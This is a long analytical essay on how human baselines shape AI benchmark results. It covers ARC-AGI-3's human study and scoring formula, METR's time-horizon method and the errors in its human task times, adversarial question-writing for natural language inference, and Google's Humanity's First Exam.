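ARC Prize tested people much more thoroughly for the third benchmark. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco (the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the number as 486). Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received about $130 plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level.

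People and models got the same short prompt and the same list of available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. If fewer than two people finished a game, its developer watched recordings to see where players got stuck. The developer then revised the game, or ARC Prize dropped it.

ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, so we can check what "100% solvable by humans" means. People played these games 342 times and finished all the levels in 145 plays, or 42 percent. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but weighting every game equally raises the average only to 45 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, while 2 of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

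The share is probably lower on the 110 private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI.

However, many players seem to have given up early. Across the whole study, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although participants could play for 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through many games and abandoned the harder ones. It attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payment rule, but those people may have understood the rule, since a player who is stuck earns nothing by staying. The 42 percent therefore reflects what paid participants did under this incentive, and more determined players would probably do better.

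The number of testers also affects a game's chance of passing the filter. The paper reports exactly ten per game, but the published table lists between 10 and 54 plays. If one person in ten can finish a game, it has a 26 percent chance of passing with ten players and a 42 percent chance with fourteen. If a game that failed with ten players were revised and tested on ten new ones, its overall chance of passing would rise from 26 to 46 percent, even if the revision didn't really improve it.

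### How the score works

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. For each level that the model finishes, divide the human baseline *h* by the model's number of actions *a*, and square the result.
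2. Cap the level's score at 1.15. Unfinished levels score zero.
3. Average the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
4. Cap the game's score at the weighted share of levels finished. In a five-level game, a model that finishes four can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7 percent.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1 percent, on that level. With a baseline of 20, the same performance scores 4 percent. Doubling the baseline quadruples the score, so the score depends heavily on which human sets the baseline.

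The 1 percent example could not occur on the official leaderboard as the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes it. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. With a baseline of 10, the model's game would end after 50 actions with a score of zero, but a baseline of 20 would let it finish the level on its last permitted action.

The squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works, and ARC Prize adapted the idea from a measure of how directly robots reach a target. Squaring has odd effects in the middle of the scale. A model that finishes all five levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 percent, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 percent.

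### From the second-best player to the median

ARC-AGI-3 launched with the second-best of ten first-time players as its baseline and a maximum score of 1.0 per level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum to 1.15.

ARC Prize gave two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still score below 100 percent because of one weak level. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI.

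A small effect is plausible for that spring's models, which scored below 1 percent mainly because they failed to finish levels, and a new baseline doesn't raise the score on an unfinished level. A small effect on people's scores is harder to explain. Someone who took 20 percent more actions than the second-best player used to score 69 percent on a level, and would now score 100 percent if the median player took that many actions. The average would rise by only half a point if the second-best and median players nearly always took almost the same number of actions.

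The word "median" also needs care. The *Scoring Methodology* takes the median among players who completed the level, and players who failed drop out. When the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the middle two:

| Players who finished the level | Player who sets the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Second-best |
| 4 or 5 | Third-best |
| 10 | Sixth-best |

If only two or three people finished a level, the baseline is therefore the same as under the old rule. Only two or three people finished the last level in five of the 25 public games, and the last level carries the most weight. If four out of ten finished, the baseline is the third-best of the ten, even though the median participant never finished. The documentation's phrase, "typical proficient human performance", is more accurate than "more typical human play", the phrase in ARC Prize's announcement.

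ARC Prize also writes that a score of 100 percent means the AI beat every level at or above the median human efficiency, which is slightly wrong under the new cap. In a five-level game, a model that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels needs only 0.70 on the fifth to reach 100 percent, which it can get with about 20 percent more actions than the baseline.

### Solvable by people, or easy for people?

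ARC Prize defends the 100 percent figure as a description of the puzzles. Its "core claim" is that at least two people on a panel of around ten beat each game, and typically five or more did. This shows the test is fair, because a model's failure cannot be explained by an impossible puzzle or a need for special training. Chollet adds that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed and that most people interested in AI would do better than the baseline. The Decoder reports that he also argues that if ordinary people can manage a new task without instructions, a general intelligence should too.

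The defence succeeds on fairness, because two out of ten people finishing an unfamiliar game in one sitting is good evidence that it can be done, whatever the other eight did. But the foundation has sometimes claimed more than this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that humans can "reliably solve the environments", which is hard to reconcile with a 42 percent completion rate, and its abstract contrasts 100 percent for humans with less than 1 percent for AI.

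That contrast mixes two scales. The human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is one system's average efficiency. A like-for-like comparison could count a game as solved by AI if at least two models finished it, or score individual people with the formula used for the models.

In *momom2's shortform*, momom2, who read the paper after the change to the median, objects that the baseline defines humans as 100 percent without analyzing how the average person scores. momom2 compares the headline contrast to "p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. From the paper's graphs, momom2 estimates that the average person would score between 40 and 80 percent.

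The published table supports that range. It gives every player's progress for the five public games that had exactly ten players. On these games, the cap for unfinished levels would limit the average player's score to about 67 percent, before any penalty for extra actions. Players finished these five games more often than the other public games, so the overall average is probably lower.

"P-hacking" is too harsh a word for rules that ARC Prize published in full. And at launch, a model scoring below 1 percent was far behind an average person at 40 percent on any scale. The choice of scale matters more for a model that scores 70 percent, which would appear well below human level but might be ahead of most of the people who took the test.

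### Where the models are now

Models have since passed that range. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released in December 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, from September. Each model can have two scores, depending on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and remembers between moves.

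| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. This difference can affect scores more than reasoning effort does. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

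The choice of harness affects how fair the comparison with people is. ARC Prize has said that humans and AI received identical information, which is true of the prompt and the list of actions, but the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it, and they presumably would have struggled too if they had forgotten what they were thinking after every move.

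The adapter is therefore closer to the conditions the human players had, at least in terms of memory. It also isn't built specially for ARC, since according to The Next Web it uses documented features that any developer can call. In other respects the models have the advantage, because thinking between moves doesn't lower their score, while the human players were timed.

With the adapter, the models clearly outperform the people in the study. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, even though that median excludes everyone who failed. The foundation calls this a major milestone but does not claim it amounts to AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

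Faisal reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed the grand-prize threshold of 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's score was 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran offline on four graphics cards and scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its counterpart scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

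These systems score far above the roughly 50 percent that the average participant scored on the semi-private set, although the puzzles were different. Their makers also prepared for the format, while the human participants had no training. Even general-purpose models may have had some practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it. Such practice would make the models' scores weaker evidence of learning from scratch, which Chollet set out to measure.

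In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored no more than 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this clear evidence that AI was far below human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence that AI had reached it. A test that people can pass is well suited to this use, in which only a low score counts as evidence. Chen's system has now answered nine out of ten of the hidden puzzles, but a leaderboard that puts humans at 100 percent would still rank it below them.

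## METR: human working time as the unit of measurement

While ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions people need to finish a level, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long people take to finish it. Its main chart places models on this scale of human time instead of comparing them with a human score, so an error in the human times can move a model up or down even when its abilities haven't changed.

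Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

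The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

### From working time to a curve

The calculation has three steps:

1. People attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, *t*. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) If there is no usable human time, a researcher estimates the length.
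2. The model attempts the task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results on all the tasks.

The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log *T* − log *t*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *T* is its 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the right side is zero and *p* is one half.

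Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and *b* is 1. Its odds of success are *T* / *t*. On a 30-minute task the odds are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance, and on an 8-hour task they are 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. The model's 80 percent horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Real curves can be much flatter. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent success, but only a little over an hour for 80 percent.

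A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Only the ratio of *t* to *T* matters in the formula, so slower people make the models look more capable. If METR had hired people who did every task in half the time, every model's horizon would be half as long, even with the same passes and fails.

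### Contractors and insiders

METR pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra pay for speed or success.

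Baseliners start each task with little or no background. An employee who has worked on the same code for a year knows where everything is and has probably seen similar bugs. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long professionals take to do equivalent work in their own jobs. If the experienced employee needed a quarter of the contractor's time, a model with an eight-hour horizon could handle tasks that take the employee two hours.

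The model also starts without background, so comparing it with a contractor is fair, but converting the horizon into an employee's working days would be a mistake. Working time depends on ability as well as familiarity. One of the original paper's main authors, listing the method's limitations for METR, writes that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the baseliners.

### When a baseliner fails

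Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Suppose one person finishes a task with no time limit in 2 hours, another finishes in 8, and a third gives up after 12. METR would leave out the third person's time and take the geometric mean of the two successes, √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Their arithmetic mean is 5 hours.

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can take the third person into account. The simplest version assumes that someone still working is as likely to finish in the next hour as in any earlier one. The estimated mean is then the total number of hours worked divided by the number of people who finished:

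(2 + 8 + 12) / 2 = 11 hours

One failure has more than doubled the mean.

METR excluded failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. This is a good reason to ignore someone who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after an hour. It is a weaker reason to ignore someone who worked properly for 12 hours and then had to leave, because that attempt still shows that the task can take more than 12 hours. Survival analysis is designed for such cases, and METR accepts that using it would increase the measured task lengths.

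In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. So leaving them out makes the models look less capable, if anything.

### How far the human times move the result

METR's list of limitations says that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Some later estimates are larger:

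| Change to the human times | Effect on 50 percent horizons | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the plain mean, not the geometric mean | About 25% longer, if all tasks lengthen alike | METR |
| Count failed attempts | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |

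The random error is large. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Such errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. The suite has few very long tasks, so one listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that was overestimated than a 40-hour task that was underestimated.

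The growth trend is much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it scales the results for old and new models equally.

Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect over the whole period. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or a little over 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, with the error growing smoothly from the shortest to the longest, the chart would show about 14 doublings instead of the actual 13, and the pace would be wrong by about 7 percent.

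The same error could matter a great deal over a single year. METR's revised figures are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, measured later in 2025, an increase of 2.4 doublings. If tasks listed at around five hours took people half that long, and the times for one-hour tasks were right, the increase would be only 1.4 doublings. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

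ErnestScribbler points to another possible bias. If stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate the growth. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

### The tasks nobody timed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number expected to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people completing only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In the old suite, 6 of the 14 long tasks had measured times.

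Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched testing software, but attributes only a small share of the changes to the switch.

Even METR's measured tasks usually have few human times, often from two successful attempts or fewer. Having too few people was one of the two common faults that Wei and colleagues found when they applied their checklist to human baselines. METR argues that adding random error to the human times barely changes the long-run trend, which the original paper set out to estimate. This is convincing for the trend, but less so for any one model's horizon.

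The 80 percent horizon illustrates how much the untimed tasks can matter. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the results with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. His best guess was that the two results differed because the reanalysis pooled tasks with measured and estimated lengths, while he calculated horizons from the measured ones only. He was surprised that critics had paid so little attention to the tasks with estimated lengths.

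Even accurate human times may not measure how difficult a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

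The scale also changes with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR's author still does not know why, given that price should roughly track the hours involved.

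### Comparing the model's curve with the human one

METR also recorded how often its baseliners succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those records to replace the fixed 50 percent threshold with the baseliners' success rate. The post fits a logistic curve to the baseliners' results, as METR does for a model, and finds the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the baseliners only on tasks shorter than that.

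On these records, the baseliners have a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for the GPT-5 results that the post used. But the baseliners' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The two success curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours, where both would succeed about 36 percent of the time.

The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. METR then released its results for Claude Opus 4.5, whose crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The previous best was 440 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

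This happened because the two curves had become almost parallel. Each time a task doubles in length, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.38 for the baseliners and 0.40 for Opus 4.5. With these rounded slopes, the curves cross at about 240 billion minutes. If the model's slope were 0.41, they would cross at about 260 million minutes, roughly a thousandth as long. The post warns against taking the figure literally, but the fitted curves do suggest that Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners at any task length of practical interest.

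That conclusion depends heavily on how reliable the baseliners were. On the human curve, they have a 22 percent chance of success on a 16-hour task. In the post, a stronger curve with a 50 percent chance at 16 hours, meant to represent people with a better incentive to finish, lowers the crossing point for Opus 4.5 from 444 billion minutes to 35.9. The baseliners' speed would matter far less. If they had done every task twice as fast with the same success rates, the crossing point would only halve.

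The post's forecast of when models would overtake people at every task length moves much less, from September to December 2026. If people had an 80 percent chance of success on 16-hour tasks, the forecast would be April 2027. These dates come from a curve that rises to infinity on a definite date. The post cautions that the statistical support for that shape depends on which of a small number of models are included.

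METR gives little weight to its baseliners' success rates because it doubts that they had enough incentive to complete long tasks. The rates can't serve as a human ceiling either. According to the review of the original paper, baseliners could fail by giving up, by submitting a wrong answer or by running out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, and failed only by submitting wrong answers. Someone who needs 16 hours for a task will fail it under an eight-hour limit, so the low human success rate on the longest tasks partly results from the time limit.

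Extending the human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3 percent. This seems far too low, since many people complete month-long projects at work. The post's explanation is that a month-long task on METR's scale might be more like proving a difficult theorem, which people often fail to do, than like an ordinary programming project. That is possible, but nobody can check it with a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours.

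The post is right that METR's 50 percent threshold is not a human standard. A better standard would require new attempts by people with enough time and a strong reason to finish.

### Horizons beyond the suite

By early 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and people guessed the lengths of most of them rather than measuring them.

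With so few hard tasks left, small choices had large effects. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR altered the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which kept its predicted success rates high for long tasks, where there was little data to correct them.

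In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* had already explained that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that measuring rapidly improving models required longer tasks.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If baseliners' true success rate on a 16-hour task were only 22 percent, METR would need about nine attempts, on average, to time two successful ones.

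METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to ...". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, so the "week" is mostly a judgement about how long the work would take a person. That judgement could have the same errors that METR found in its earlier estimates.

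METR also added some tasks that need judgement and whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. None was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Every model a year earlier had been clearly below the bar. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

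Faisal also reports calculations by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. Naam put the models' 80 percent horizons on real work at the two companies at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Some of the gap may also come from the human times, if the companies based theirs on employees who already know the code.

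## People who write questions to defeat a model

In adversarial data collection, a person writes questions while a model answers them, and earns a bonus for each valid question the model gets wrong. This differs from METR's tasks, where people and models do the same work separately. Researchers took up the method at the end of the 2010s, when models were overtaking the human scores on GLUE and similar benchmarks within a year or two of their release.

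Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Each question took four steps:

1. An online worker saw a short passage and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The worker wrote a statement that deserved that label, given the passage.
3. The model labelled the statement, and the worker saw how probable it considered each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times later.
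4. If the model chose a different label, two other people checked the statement. A third settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded statements that were still in dispute.

One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model chose "neither". The worker guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement look ambiguous.

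### Three rounds of attack

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the statements they had just collected, and the workers attacked that one next. The targets were BERT and then RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same general design. Both percentages in this table are shares of all the statements that workers wrote:

| Round | Model under attack | Apparent errors | Errors that other people confirmed | Average tries per passage |
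|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The third round added news, fiction and court transcripts. On its Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds, the confirmed error rate fell again, to 6.9 percent.

Some of the drop in error rate after round 1 may come from raising the limit on tries from five to ten. The extra tries are mainly on passages where the worker is already failing to fool the model, which lowers the error rate per statement even if the model is no better.

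The checkers confirmed 62 percent of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about 49 percent in the later rounds. As the models improved, a larger share of their apparent mistakes were probably the writer's own mistakes or statements that people read differently. Without the checkers, about half of the later test questions would have been doubtful.

These error rates are out of date. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, scored above chance on the round 2 and 3 questions without any training on adversarial examples. Most of the other models trained the same way in that study still scored at about chance.

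### What the attackers are for

Human attackers' success rate gives a reference point for how easily a model can be made to fail. Ordinary online workers defeated one of the best language models of 2019 with about one in twelve of the statements they wrote, and more skilled attackers might have done better.

The attackers also produce training examples. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, its score on round 1 questions rose from 45.1 to 72.6 percent. On MNLI, an ordinary inference test, it rose only from 89.8 to 90.3. In an experiment by Kaushik and colleagues with a single round of collection, adversarial training data likewise improved accuracy on adversarial tests but not on others.

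Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few, so in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* they ran 20 rounds with three separate groups of workers, who wrote statements about the same ten paragraphs. One group saw no model, one attacked a model that never changed, and one attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers and other specialists then wrote a test of about 1,000 statements without using a model, so that it would not favour either kind of training.

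Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth round, a model trained on adversarial statements, written to defeat a model that kept changing, made 26 percent fewer errors than one trained on ordinary statements. The amount of data can't explain this, because fewer adversarial statements survived checking (6,911, against 7,684 ordinary ones). The adversarial statements were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar, presumably because a trick stopped earning bonuses once the model had learned it.

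This is good evidence that adversarial training data helps if collection goes on long enough. But the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to new texts.

### A test made of one model's failures

Data that is good for training may still make an unfair test. The Adversarial NLI test sets contain only statements that fooled the model their writers were targeting, so BERT, the target in round 1, scored zero on that round's test.

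Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so B also misses only 10 of the 100 questions that A misses. On a test made of A's 100 failures, A scores 0 percent and B scores 90. On a test made of B's failures, the scores are reversed. A weaker model C that misses 200 of the 1,000 questions, again independently, would score about 80 percent on A's failures and appear far better than A, despite making twice as many mistakes on the full set.

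If a test consists of questions that model A got wrong, model B's score is the share of A's mistakes that it doesn't repeat. Real models' mistakes overlap because some questions are hard for all of them. If B repeated 60 of A's 100 mistakes, it would score 40 percent, and it could raise that score by making different mistakes without making fewer overall.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial tests mainly because a developer could climb the leaderboard by avoiding the data that the attacked model learned from, so that the two models make different mistakes. They add that keeping only the questions the attacked model gets wrong can remove whole skills from the test if that model has already mastered them, so a new model loses no points for lacking those skills.

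The results of Adversarial NLI bear them out. Here BERT and RoBERTa have both trained on the same two ordinary datasets:

| Test | Model that workers attacked | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa beats BERT on the ordinary test but falls behind it in rounds 2 and 3, where guessing would score 33 percent. The questions in those rounds targeted other RoBERTa models, which had more training than the one in this table. Evidently, a model can lose points on questions written to defeat similar models.

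Phang and colleagues looked for the same effect in 18 models, using an automatic filter in place of human writers. For each model in turn, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text, then tested all 18 models on the rest. Almost every model dropped in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, and none rose. When they filtered MNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45 percent, though most had scored between 80 and 90 before filtering. They acknowledge that some reshuffling is expected, because when every model is close to guessing, the order depends on a few questions.

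The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed, and more so when the model behind it was stronger. Some of these questions may only be difficult, but others probably have a wrong answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 90 percent of the other 980 correctly. It gets 98 of those 980 wrong, and it is also marked wrong on the 20 faulty questions because it answers them correctly. A test made of the questions it failed has 118 questions, and 17 percent of them have a wrong key, compared with 2 percent of the original set.

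Wrong reference answers can be common on difficult tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

### The defenders' reply

Nie and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In rounds 2 and 3, workers faced a model picked at random from several on each turn, which made it harder to exploit any one model's quirks. The method also works with any model, so researchers could include more varied ones. If a test becomes too easy, they can collect another round.

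However, the models were all versions of RoBERTa from different training runs, and the table shows that using several did not remove the disadvantage to RoBERTa as a family. More varied targets would help, but only the models used as targets. Suppose the test consists of the 190 questions that A or B missed. A and B now tie at 47 percent, as equally able models should, but an equally able model D, whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would score about 90 percent.

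The stronger defence of adversarial tests is that they are harder for nearly every model, including those nobody attacked. Phang and colleagues also found this, and stronger models still tended to do better on the questions that people had written. So such a test can show that models have weaknesses, even if it ranks them unfairly. Phang and colleagues recommend not using the attacked models to measure a test's difficulty.

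Bowman and Dahl accept one adversarial design, a competition in which people attack every model and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each model answers wrongly. This treats the models alike if the attackers are equally skilled and have the same number of tries.

Testers can also look for questions that many models miss. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that eight models all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs, and treats such shared failures as better evidence of a common limitation than errors confined to one model or family. That is reasonable if someone has checked the answer key, since a wrong answer in the key would also make every good model fail.

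### Humanity's First Exam

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) filtered questions by both models' failures and people's successes. The exam tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants.

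To qualify, a seed question had to get at least one wrong answer from five models that each tried it four times. Reviewers also had to judge it simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final set.

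Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, and scores across all 18 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the strict measure. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and independently over the exam, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶). Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families, about 10 of the 136. Clustered mistakes are better than random ones for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because it may be possible to learn which kinds of question not to give it.

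Many of those questions probably involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of all wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions, or 58 percent of the exam, include images, so images caused roughly twice as many errors per question as text. The most common errors were misjudged positions, directions and paths, followed by miscounted objects.

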